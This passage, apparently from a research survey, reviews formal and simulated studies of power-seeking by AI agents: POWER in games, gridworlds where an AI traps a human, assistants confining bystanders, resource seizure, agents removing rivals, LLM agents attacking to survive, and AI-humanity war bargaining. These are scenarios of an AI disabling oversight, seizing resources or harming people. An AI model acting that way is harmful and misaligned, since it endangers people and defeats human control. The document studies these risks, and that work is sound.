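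Stavrianos planned to extend the definition to games with sequences of moves, and later simulations measure POWER in gridworlds where a human agent and an AI agent move repeatedly. Turner said that he and Stavrianos were not trying to capture some kinds of power, such as the power to bully an opponent in the game of Chicken. In that game, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver can bully the other into swerving by convincing him that he will tear off his own steering wheel.

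The model also has a fixed list of players, and no action removes anyone from it. One could add an outcome in which the technician is dead, but the constant-sum assumption would determine the robot's reward for it. Suppose the two rewards add up to 1, and the technician gets 0 if the robot locks her out of everything. If she also gets 0 for dying, the robot gets 1 either way and has no preference between locking her out and killing her. If she gets −5 for dying, the robot gets 6 for killing her.

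In that second version, the robot prefers to kill the technician only because the model makes every loss to her an equal gain to the robot. A robot that cares only about how the shelves are arranged gains nothing from her suffering in itself, so a constant-sum game is the wrong model for it, even if the two compete for the storeroom.

### Partly shared interests

Stavrianos proposed a general principle of "power-scarcity": when one player in a multiplayer game gains POWER, another tends to lose it. When a commenter asked whether this holds outside constant-sum games, he said it was a conjecture. He had proved only the constant-sum case, and had a strong suspicion about the opposite extreme, in which all players receive the same reward.

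He suspected that, with identical rewards, total POWER equals the sum of what each player would have in the best case. As worded, this can't be true of every set of strategies, or even of every equilibrium. Suppose a robot and a technician each get 1 if they meet in the workshop, 0.2 if they meet in the storeroom and 0 if they miss each other. If both go to the storeroom, neither can do better by going elsewhere alone, and each has a POWER of 0.2. If both go to the workshop, each has a POWER of 1. The claim holds only if the players coordinate on the best outcome, in which case both gain.

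The prisoner's dilemma lies between the extremes. In one version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player's POWER is 3 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects.

| Game | Strategies | Equilibrium? | Each player's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | Both always show heads | No | 1 | 2 |
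| Matching pennies | Both mix evenly | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Meeting | Both go to the storeroom | Yes | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Meeting | Both go to the workshop | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | No | 3 | 6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect | Yes | 1 | 2 |

Both players' POWER triples when they go from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so one player's gain need not be the other's loss. But each player does better by defecting, and when both defect, their total POWER falls from 6 to 2. This gives some support to the idea that capable, self-interested agents can make power scarce even when their interests are not directly opposed. It also suggests that the remedy is to make cooperation stable, for example through enforceable agreements.

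A follow-up post, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), looks for a number that would place any game on the scale between the two extremes. Its main candidate is

α = (largest total reward any outcome gives) − (sum of each player's own largest reward)

If one outcome is best for everyone, α is 0. Otherwise α is negative, and its size measures how far the group falls short of everyone getting their best outcome at once. α is −2 in both matching pennies (0 − 2) and the prisoner's dilemma (4 − 6).

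The post attributes this match to the arbitrary size of the rewards, which exposes a weakness in the measure. Multiplying one player's rewards by ten can greatly change α without changing the player's preferences. Adding a very unlikely outcome, such as winning the lottery, can also greatly change α. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) avoids the problem of scale by standardising the rewards before comparing them, but it uses the comparison to study how well AI agents serve the people who delegate to them, rather than to study POWER. The 2021 post ends with open questions, including how its measure relates to power-scarcity.

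Stavrianos, again writing as midco, had tried another route in April 2021 with a quantity he called IMPACT. It measures how much an action shifts the expected value of some outcome:

IMPACT = E[outcome, given the action and its direct causes] − E[outcome, given only those causes]

He proves that the variances of all the IMPACTs on an outcome add up to no more than the variance of the outcome. For example, if n people each toss a coin and the outcome is the number of heads, each toss shifts the expected number by half a head up or down. Each IMPACT then has a variance of 1/4, so together they reach the limit of n/4. If the group instead wins whenever the number of heads is odd, no single toss has any IMPACT, although the tosses together decide the result.

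This limit doesn't depend on the players wanting different things, so it is more general than the constant-sum theorem. But it applies to influence over a given outcome, and players who want the same outcome may not mind who influences it. Stavrianos described the work as unreviewed, and conjectured but did not prove a link between IMPACT and POWER.

### Measuring power over others

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure power-over directly. In their definition, one player's power over another is the most it could cost the other by acting against it for a single step:

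power of j over i = (i's expected reward if everyone follows their policy) − (i's expected reward if j makes the worst possible move for i now)

The definition counts only harm that j could have avoided. If i loses the same 10 points whatever j does, j has no power over i.

Li and Dennis then train agents to maximise their task reward minus λ times the power that others have over them, where λ sets how much the agents care about being vulnerable. Their main theorem is that a finite game always has an equilibrium under this objective. Nash's theorem doesn't guarantee this directly because the penalty depends on the players' strategies. They therefore construct a second game, in which an adversary may seize control of a teammate for one step, and show that it gives each policy the same value as the penalised objective does. The proof uses λ as the probability of an attack, so it covers values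 of λ from 0 to 1.

One of their examples shows how power-over can fall without any loss of power-to. Each player can make a safe move that always earns 2, or a risky move that earns 3 unless the other player attacks and reduces this to 0. The risky move gives the other player a power of 3 over you, and the safe move gives it none. With the penalty of λ per unit of this power, the risky move is worth 3 − 3λ and the safe move is worth 2, so the safe move is better if λ exceeds 1/3. By Stavrianos's definition, the other player's POWER is 3 whichever move you make, because it can still earn 3 for itself.

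Li and Dennis also tested the idea in a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two agents share the reward for making soup. The fastest arrangement produces nine soups, but it has one cook using a shared pot that the other can spoil with a wrong ingredient. If both use private pots further away, they make eight. With λ at 0.25, agents trained with the penalty got about 10 per cent less reward than agents trained only on the task, and had less than half as much power over each other. In a variant where a wrong ingredient causes an explosion that deducts 100,000 points, the average power over each cook fell from more than 100,000 to less than 140.

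The agents reduce each other's power because their designers penalise that power, so the experiments don't show that ordinary agents would do the same. However, a robot trained this way would have a reason to move out of range of the technician's remote control, disable the remote or kill her. Any of these would reduce the penalty to zero, provided that she then had no other way to reduce its reward. The cooks could work apart but could not remove each other from the kitchen.

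## What happens in simulations with a human agent and an AI agent?

The constant-sum theorem assumes that players have opposed interests. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (the forum name of Simon Suo) (2022) studied agents with unrelated goals. They placed two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, in small grid worlds and calculated each agent's POWER for every pair of positions. In the examples they report, positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less, even though the agents' goals were unrelated. They call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

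### How the simulation works

At each step, both agents move to a neighbouring cell or stay where they are. A joint state is a pair of positions, one for each agent, and each agent's reward function gives every joint state a number between 0 and 1. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw a reward function for each agent. The two functions can be identical, unrelated or something in between.
2. Let the human learn the best policy for its reward function while the AI moves at random.
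3. Freeze the human's policy, and let the AI learn the best policy for its own reward function against it.
4. Work out the reward each agent can expect from every joint state when both follow these policies, and average over many draws.

Each agent's POWER then follows the single-agent formula, except that V_H for the human and V_A for the AI replace the optimal value. V_A is the highest value the AI can get against the human's frozen policy. V_H is the value the human gets from that frozen policy after the AI has learned to exploit it, with no chance for the human to respond. In Stavrianos's definition, by contrast, every player's POWER is the best it could do given what the others are doing.

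If both agents kept responding to each other, they might settle into any of several equilibria, and POWER would have no single value. Freezing the human's policy avoids this problem. The order of learning also reflects an assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that their behavior would seem fixed by comparison. We can therefore learn little from the model about an AI and a human of roughly equal ability.

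### Unrelated goals on a small grid

The smallest world is a 3×3 grid. Each agent can be in any of nine cells, which makes 81 joint states. The centre offers the most moves and the corners the fewest.

When the two agents have identical reward functions, they have identical POWER in every joint state, because they always receive the same reward at the same time. The human then benefits from the AI's freedom. The human has slightly more POWER when it is in a corner and the AI is in the centre (0.921) than when their positions are swapped (0.914), because the AI is better at pursuing their shared goal.

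If the reward functions are unrelated, the human has the most POWER when it is in the centre and the AI is in a corner. Moving the AI to the centre lowers the human's POWER. Across the 81 joint states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.5, so states that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less.

To find out how much agreement would remove this conflict, the experimenters gradually increased the correlation between the agents' goals. The correlation in POWER reached zero when the goals correlated at about 0.2. This threshold depends on how they mixed the goals. At 0.2, the agents have the same reward function in one draw out of five and unrelated ones in the other four. Each state's POWER is a weighted average of its values in those two cases, so the draws with perfect agreement offset the conflict in the other four, where the AI is as much in conflict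 with the human as before.

The experimenters warn that the curve depends strongly on this mixing scheme, and that correlation is too crude a measure of alignment for real applications. Two agents' rewards could correlate highly overall even if the states the AI likes best are the ones the human likes least.

### Who loses from whose freedom

The results on the small grid are more one-sided than a negative correlation suggests. The human's POWER fell when the AI had more options, so the human would have gained if something had restricted the AI. But the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human stood, so the AI had little to gain by restricting the human.

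A two-room example, not taken from the experiments, shows how this can happen. The technician and the robot each settle in either the workshop or the storeroom. Each agent has an independent, uniformly random reward for each of the four combinations. The technician chooses first and assumes that the robot is equally likely to end up in either room, as the human in the simulation does. The robot then chooses, knowing where she is.

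| Who can choose a room | Technician's expected reward | Robot's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Only the technician | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Only the robot | 0.50 | 0.67 |

If the robot has to stay in a known room, the technician picks the better of two combinations, which is worth 2/3 on average. If the robot is free to move, she can only pick the room with the better average, and the robot then chooses for its own reasons, so she gets about 0.62. The robot gets 2/3 whether or not she can choose, because it always knows where she will be, so it would gain nothing by confining her.

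The technician loses expected reward only because her reward depends on where the robot is. If it depended only on her own room, she would expect 2/3 whatever the robot did. The grid simulations work the same way. Harris and simonsdsuo explain in a footnote that every pair of positions has its own random reward, so when the AI moves, the human faces a completely different set of rewards for the cells it could move to. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, and the agents had no physical contact, each agent's POWER would also depend only on its own position, and the correlation across all 81 joint states would be exactly zero.

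This assumption is easier to defend for the human than for the AI. People care what a powerful AI does with its freedom, and in the example, the technician loses out even if the robot doesn't care about her. But if the assumption holds only for the human, the result shows that the human would prefer a less capable AI, without showing that the AI has any reason to act against anyone.

### Blocking the way in a maze

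The larger world is a maze with 31 open cells, where the two agents again have unrelated goals. Harris and simonsdsuo first let the agents pass through each other, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. They then added a rule that the agents can't occupy the same cell, which leaves 31 × 30 = 930 and lets one agent block the other. The table gives the correlation between the two agents' POWER in each case.

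| Discount rate γ | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Short-sighted agents conflict less when they can't occupy the same cell. In one pair of joint states, the human's position is fixed and the AI is either beside it in a corridor or at a junction. When the agents can overlap, the human has more POWER with the AI in the corridor (0.680 against 0.653), because the AI has fewer options there. When they can't overlap, the human has more POWER with the AI at the junction (0.651 against 0.640), because an AI in the next cell is in the way. The AI also loses POWER when the human is next to it. Both agents therefore have more POWER when they are apart, so their interests partly align.

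For far-sighted agents, blocking makes the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right, and an AI near the entrance can trap the human inside. The human's POWER is especially low in the two cells where it can be trapped, and the AI's POWER is highest when the human is in one of them. The experimenters observed, anecdotally, that this pattern appeared fairly abruptly as they raised γ above about 0.9.

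The final column of the table is the same for both kinds of agent, so far-sighted agents that can block each other are no more opposed overall than short-sighted ones. The source of the conflict differs, however, because only the far-sighted AI gains from being able to trap the human.

Physical contact therefore removes part of the earlier asymmetry. Suppose the robot in the two-room example could also decide which room the technician stays in. It could then choose among all four combinations, so its expected reward would rise from 0.67 to 0.80, while hers would fall from 0.62 to 0.50. The robot would benefit from restricting her because it could secure outcomes that it couldn't otherwise. The AI in the maze probably gains for a similar reason, since its rewards depend on the human's position and it can keep the human in the corridor or let the human leave.

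A robot whose goal involved only its own position would have less reason to trap anyone. It might still trap someone to keep a passage clear, but it could often go around them instead.

### What the grid experiments leave open

The AI's high POWER near the corridor shows that being able to trap the human is valuable on average across goals, but not how often an optimal AI would do it. As in the example of the robot and the porch, a position can have high POWER without being on the best route for most goals.

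The human's frozen policy also makes trapping easier. The human learned to navigate the maze while the AI was moving at random, so it never learned that the dead end was dangerous. A human who could adapt might stay out of the corridor or leave it as soon as the AI approached. In early tests, Harris and simonsdsuo found that the AI's behaviour during the human's training affected the results fairly strongly. If the AI followed a fixed, predictable policy then, instead of moving at random, the human tended to be less robust once the AI began to optimise against it.

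Neither world contains an action that removes the human. Adding one to the two-room example would create two more outcomes, with the robot alone in one room or the other. Removing her would then be best for half of all goals if she still chose her own room, but for only a third if the robot could also choose her room. As with the obstructor's key, removal is best for fewer goals when the robot has a way to control her.

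Harris and simonsdsuo ran hundreds of experiments but had room to describe only a handful, which they regard as existence proofs. They say their conclusions are grounded in "anecdotal examples rather than in a systematic investigation". They expect the conflict between agents with unrelated goals to be fairly robust, but say that they could be wrong and that it would be good news if they were. They also note that real rewards are usually sparser than the uniform random ones they used.

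### Agents that pursue empowerment

Other simulations use empowerment, the measure from the game-playing experiments that Turner and colleagues mention. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of the agent's actions and the state that follows, which is the most an observer could learn about the actions from that state. Two agents locked in separate rooms have different empowerment if only one has a key.

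Empowerment doesn't depend on a distribution of reward functions, so these simulations avoid the problem of random rewards over joint positions. But here too the researchers made empowerment the agents' objective, so the results don't show whether agents with other goals would seek it.

*Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the field, reports that when agents each maximise their own empowerment, the outcome depends heavily on the scenario. In some scenarios, one agent can gain empowerment only by reducing the other's. In others, selfish agents all end up with a lot of it, and in others still they settle into something like a Nash equilibrium.

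*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) shows that relative strength can decide which of these happens. In the model, each agent treats the others' actions as noise that interferes with its control over its own future. The researchers look for an equilibrium by repeatedly letting each agent respond to the rest. Unlike the human in the maze, each agent here can adapt to the other.

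The simplest simulated system has two pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent turns its own pendulum and tries to maximise its empowerment, meaning its influence over that pendulum's angle. If one agent is much stronger, its pendulum tends to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon holds the weaker agent's pendulum back. If the two have similar strength, both pendulums can reach the upright position together. Each agent then generally has less empowerment than a dominant agent would, so the stronger agent benefits from the imbalance.

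When the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand agent could get upright across a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could not get upright alone.

Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that normally align with their neighbours. As the flock converges on one direction, each agent loses control over its own heading. When each agent instead maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, which preserved everyone's control and kept average empowerment much higher. In a separate run with 100 agents, all but one maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, while the others gave up control over their own direction and moved together in the opposite direction to the leader.

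These systems contain no people and no action that destroys another agent. The strong pendulum doesn't need to remove the weak one, and holds it back only because the tendon connects them. But the results suggest that the simulations with a frozen human represent one extreme, in which the AI is so much stronger that the human can't resist.

### When an assistant helps one person

An AI can also disempower one person while trying to empower another. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) places three agents in a gridworld: a user, an assistant that tries to increase the user's empowerment, and a bystander. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal square, and in some layouts they must pick up a key first. They can share the square, so both can earn the reward. The assistant doesn't know either one's goal.

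In the first layout, boxes trap the user in a corner, and the bystander has to leave through a narrow hallway. The assistant learns to free the user by pushing a box into the hallway, which shuts the bystander in. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it has no reason to, because its objective doesn't include the bystander's empowerment.

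Yang and colleagues found the same effect both when the assistant could only push boxes and when it had no body and could move any box on the grid. In another version, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four time steps, and it used this ability increasingly often during training. The effect appeared with all four measures of the user's freedom: an estimate of empowerment, the variety of places the user might end up, the number of states the user could reach, and the entropy (unpredictability) of the user's final state.

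The researchers then varied the positions of the key and the goal in the first layout. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 versions. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box into the bystander's way. The conflict persisted when the two people had different goals, which supports the researchers' view that the conflict comes from the layout and the assistant's ability to change it.

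The paper's appendix gives a general condition for this kind of harm. Compare the trained assistant with some reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Let η be the total extra weight the trained assistant puts on actions that help the user at the bystander's expense, let δ be the least that each such action costs the bystander, and let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. The bystander ends up with less empowerment if

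η × δ > ε

For example, if η is 10 and δ is 0.2, the bystander loses at least 2 units through these actions, and is worse off overall unless the assistant's other behaviour gives back at least 2. The condition is useful for tracking harms, but it assumes that the assistant chooses harmful actions often enough, which the simulations test.

The simulations also start from situations that favour disempowerment. Yang and colleagues say that disempowerment doesn't occur in every layout and requires a bottleneck. They began their examples with the user trapped to make the contrast as strong as possible, though they don't think this is strictly necessary. Their random layout generator also traps the user with boxes and is designed to keep the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the bystander begins with freedom to lose. The figure of 106 in 110 therefore shows that the result doesn't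 depend on where the goal is in one building, but it doesn't estimate how often assistants would harm bystanders in general.

Still, unlike the theorems and the maze, the study shows an assistant learning to confine a person who was neither its target nor its rival. It learned this through ordinary reinforcement learning, without anyone calculating an optimal policy. Its objective already rewarded control over the environment, though on someone else's behalf, so the result doesn't show that an assistant with an ordinary task would do the same.

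### Counting everyone's power

One remedy is to train the assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. When Yang and colleagues did this, the assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest. The user received less reward than with an assistant that served only the user. In the layout they illustrate, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

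A sum can still favour one person heavily, because it treats a gain for someone with many options as equal to the same gain for someone with almost none. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that gives more weight to people with little power. They measure a person's power in bits:

power = log₂ X, where X = sum over possible goals of (probability of achieving the goal)^ζ

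When ζ is above 1, reliable options count for more than gambles. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has an X of 2, or one bit of power. If ζ is 2, someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has an X of 4 × 1/4 = 1, or zero bits.

In the simplest version of the objective, the robot minimises the sum of 1/X across all people. Suppose it can give the user two bits and the bystander none, or give each of them one bit. An assistant that maximised total bits would be indifferent, since both options total two. Under the new objective, the first option scores 1/4 + 1 = 1.25 and the second 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so the robot chooses to give each person one bit. In a gridworld example by Heitzig and Potham, a robot that maximises human power fetches a key, opens a door for the human and moves out of the way.

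## When others hold resources the agent wants, is taking them optimal?

The shutdown theorems don't model resources, but an earlier paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), does. Its main theorem gives conditions under which every optimal strategy takes new resources from a region where the agent doesn't care what happens. If people live in that region, the agent can ruin them even though it is indifferent to them.

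### Regions and cheap lunches

The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent allots some of its resources to each region and chooses an action there. The resources it allots determine which actions are open to it, and an action may use resources up, preserve them or produce new ones. The term covers technology as well as energy and matter. The agent stops after a finite number of steps, and its utility is a sum over the states in which the regions end up:

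U = U₁(final state of region 1) + … + Uₙ(final state of region n)

The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there.

A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that brings in at least one new resource and never uses any up, although it may need some resources to get started. The theorem has three conditions:

- The agent is indifferent to the region.
- The region offers a cheap lunch that ties up nothing the agent needs elsewhere.
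- With the new resources, the agent can do better in the other regions than it ever could without them.

Every optimal strategy then takes at least one new resource from the region, because any strategy that takes nothing from it can be improved. The agent can add the cheap lunch and use the proceeds to carry out the better plan elsewhere. This raises the rest of the sum and leaves the region's own term unchanged, since the agent is indifferent to the region.

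A companion theorem covers an agent that cares slightly about the region's state. Let Δ be the largest difference that state can make to the agent's utility. The conclusion still holds if the resources would increase the agent's utility elsewhere by more than Δ.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find these theorems trivial. The theorems are also narrower than they sound. "At least one new resource" could be an hour of sunlight, so the general result doesn't imply that the agent takes everything in the region. The term "cheap lunch" is meant to cover actions that gain back at least the resources they use, such as building solar panels, but the formal definition allows no step that uses a resource up. A raid that burns fuel doesn't count as a cheap lunch, even if it would bring in many times the fuel it burned.

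### The Bit Universe

The paper's example does show an agent stripping a region of its resources. In the "Bit Universe", each region is a row of m cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. Burning a 0 or a 1 gives the agent one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. The agent can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

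Suppose the agent gives one region a weight of zero, and the other regions start with at least m zeros between them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then burns all the cells in the unweighted region, or all but one.

In a small version, the robot's own region starts as 0000, and each 1 in it is worth 1. The region where people live starts as 0110, and they want it to stay that way. Using only its own cells, the robot can burn two and flip two, for a utility of 2. If it burns all four of the people's cells, it can flip all four of its own. The table gives the best result for three weights on the people's region.

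| Worth of a 1 in the people's region | Robot's region at the end | People's region at the end | Robot's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1111 | XXXX | 4 |
| 0.75 | 111X | X11X | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1XXX | 1111 | 9 |

The people lose their arrangement in every row. In the last row, the robot burns three of its own cells, mostly to improve the people's region by its own standard. This leaves the people worse off because they wanted the zeros. They are safe only if the robot values 0110 itself. Burning their cells raises the value of the robot's region from 2 to 4, so the robot leaves them alone if it values 0110 at more than 2 above any other arrangement.

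Nothing in the Bit Universe stands for a person. The robot burns the same four cells whether the technician depends on them or nobody has ever lived there. If they are her food supply, she starves, but the robot gains nothing from her death and has no reason to follow her if she leaves empty-handed. The harm comes entirely from the use of things she needs. (If the matter in her body is also worth burning, as Bostrom's footnote about human beings as physical resources suggests, the same indifference kills her directly.)

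### Trade, force and abundance

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer writers who expect powerful machines to be peaceful, some of whom argue that trade and cooperation are useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this for a machine that isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But they conclude that an agent trades only as long as trading gains it more than taking resources "by force or other means", and that a machine that could gain far more by rearranging the human region would do so.

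Benson-Tilsen and Soares reject the argument, made by others, that a powerful agent would leave the Earth alone because space contains so much energy and matter, since the agent can take both. It would spare the Earth only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded, which they find hard to believe. By their figures, a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds around 100 million joules.

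This reply assumes the agent can act in every region at once, as it can in the model. An agent with a limited number of machines would send them first to wherever they gained the most, which might be the asteroid belt. But if it could keep building machines, this would only delay their arrival on Earth.

The theorems don't show whether taking resources by force is better than trading for them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define "seizing resources" as any action that increases the agent's pool, so a robot that sweeps the technician's floor in return for electricity and one that cuts into her cable are both seizing resources. Which action is optimal depends on what the modeller assumes each would yield, including how the technician would react. As in the Markov model, her reactions are a fixed part of the environment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can handle other agents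 only if the agent has some general way to predict the results of acting in the regions where those others live.

### Learning to knock out a rival

In experiments with learning agents, the rival can act too. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) puts two agents in a grid world called Gathering, where each earns 1 for every apple it collects and a new apple appears in the same place after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam that, after two hits, removes the other from the game for a set number of steps. A hit earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition while the other agent is gone.

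Some arithmetic, not taken from the paper, shows when attacking a rival is worthwhile. Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple every two steps, and one apple appears every five steps. Two agents who share get 0.1 apples per step each, and an agent alone gets 0.2. If aiming takes five steps and removes the rival for 25, the attacker misses 0.5 apples while aiming and gains an extra 2.5 while the rival is gone. Now suppose one apple appears every step. Each agent then picks 0.5 per step whether or not the other is there, so an attacker misses 2.5 apples while aiming and gains nothing from removing the rival.

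After 40 million steps of training, the agents had learned much the same thing. They fired often when apples were scarce and a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful or the removal was brief. Leibo and colleagues then played their more aggressive agents against their less aggressive ones and recorded the scores. Most of the worlds that posed a dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. In these, an agent scored higher by attacking even against an aggressive rival, because two agents that keep knocking each other out each get time alone with the apples.

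Far-sighted agents attacked more, since an attack takes time now and brings its reward later. But when apples were very abundant, even far-sighted agents did not learn to attack. Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of hitting a moving target, which takes more capacity to learn than picking apples does. In their second game, Wolfpack, agents with larger networks cooperated more. Two wolves can earn a larger reward by catching prey together, and coordinating the hunt is the harder skill. Whether greater ability led to more conflict or more cooperation therefore depended on which was harder to learn.

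Removing a rival can have a different value in games where overharvesting destroys the shared resource. In a game by Perolat and colleagues (2017), as *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) describes it, apples regrow faster when there are more apples nearby, so agents that harvest greedily destroy their own supply. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses a similar game in which a patch stripped of apples doesn't regrow during that round, and players can fire a beam that removes anyone it hits for 50 steps. The paper notes that players can use the beam to shrink the group and so reduce pressure on the apples. An agent in this game has a reason to remove others even if it cares only about preserving the apple supply.

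Knocking out another agent can backfire in Cleanup, one of two games in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a paper on policies that language models write. Apples regrow only if someone keeps a river clean, and cleaning lowers the reward of the agent that does it. Knocking out the cleaner could leave everyone without apples.

Agents in these games cannot disarm a rival, fence off half the orchard or make a deal. The beam is their only way to stop a rival, just as removing the obstructor was the robot's only option until it could take her key. The experiments show that agents learn to remove a competitor when removal takes little effort, is useful and is the only method available.

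### Language models with little energy left

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) lets language models kill other agents permanently, which Gathering does not allow. It adapts Sugarscape, a classic simulation of simple creatures that forage on a grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and a food source supplies 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can send messages, give energy away, use 150 units to reproduce, or "attack and kill" a neighbour to get its energy. The instructions describe these rules but don't give the model any goal, including survival.

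In the harshest test, two agents start side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. The table shows how often the models attacked, how often they shared, and how often they attacked when they were also told in the instructions that they were players in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
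| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |

These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials for each model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 36 to nearly 100 per cent. For a model that never attacked in six trials, the interval runs from 0 to 46 per cent.

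Scarcity seems to matter. In a longer simulation with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked only occasionally. But the two settings differ in more than the food supply, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity. Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but their results support this only weakly, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the two-agent trials.

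Another of their experiments bears on whether an agent that avoids its own death will also kill. They told each model to fetch a treasure, and in one version the route crossed a lethal poison zone. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the route was safe but only a third of the time when it was poisoned, yet neither attacked anyone in the scarcity test. Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied despite the poison and attacked in half of its scarcity trials. Among these three models, the ones that avoided the poison were not the ones that attacked other agents.

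Here again, an agent can get another's energy only as a gift or by killing that agent, because the rules don't include stealing without killing. The models also weren't calculating an optimal policy. Masumori and Ikegami think the models learned survival habits from human writing, which is full of them.

### From an optimal policy to an equilibrium

An optimal policy is the best response to an environment with fixed rules. In Gathering, each agent's environment included another agent that was also learning, so what worked early in training might not work later. Agents that learned from larger stores of past experience fired less, probably because their rivals had become better at dodging.

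Suppose that each night the robot can raid the technician's storeroom or stay away, and she can stand guard or sleep. If the robot raids, it takes 10 units from her if she is asleep, but loses 10 if she is on guard. She loses 2 units by standing guard. If she always sleeps, the robot's optimal policy is to raid every night. But if it raids every night, she will stand guard, and it will lose units by raiding. If it then stops, she will go back to sleeping.

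In the only equilibrium, the technician guards each night with probability 1/2 and the robot raids with probability 1/5. The robot then gains 10 × 1/2 − 10 × 1/2 = 0 on average from a raid, the same as from staying away. The technician loses 10 × 1/5 = 2 on average by sleeping, the same as by guarding. Raiding every night is optimal against a technician who never reacts, but it isn't part of any equilibrium if she does.

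In this equilibrium, she loses sleep and the robot's raids gain it nothing on average. Both would do better if she handed over a small amount each week and the robot stayed away, provided each could trust the other.

### Bargaining in the shadow of a fight

Political scientists study the same problem in war. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) argues that, under very broad conditions, rational states can find a settlement that both prefer to a risky and destructive fight, because the two sides can divide whatever the settlement saves from destruction.

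Suppose an AI system and humanity dispute 100 units of resources. The AI would win a war with probability 0.9 and take everything, and the war would cost each side 8 units. Then

AI's value of fighting = 0.9 × 100 − 8 = 82

humanity's value of fighting = 0.1 × 100 − 8 = 2

The AI prefers any deal that gives it more than 82 units to war. Humanity prefers any deal that leaves it more than 2, which means the AI gets less than 98. Both sides therefore do better with any deal that gives the AI between 82 and 98 than they would by fighting. This 16-unit range equals their combined losses from war.

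A deal in this range disempowers people without removing them. Suppose humanity holds 60 units and the AI 40. The AI would rather fight than keep 40, and humanity would rather give way than fight, so humanity's holding shrinks from 60 to somewhere between 2 and 18 without a fight. People survive because the AI would lose something by killing them, and a deal gets it nearly as much as killing them would, or more.

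Whether people survive for long depends on what the units are. If they need at least 15 to live, a smaller share would starve them, so they would do better to fight for their one-in-ten chance of winning. Only deals that give the AI between 82 and 85 units would then prevent a fight.

The balance of power also matters. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 99 per cent, fighting is worth 1 − 8 = −7 to humanity, which would then accept a deal that left it nothing. The argument for peace still holds, but it no longer implies that people keep anything they own.

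### Why deals fail

Wars still happen. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to AI systems with roughly human abilities and finds that the usual causes of war are especially strong in their case.

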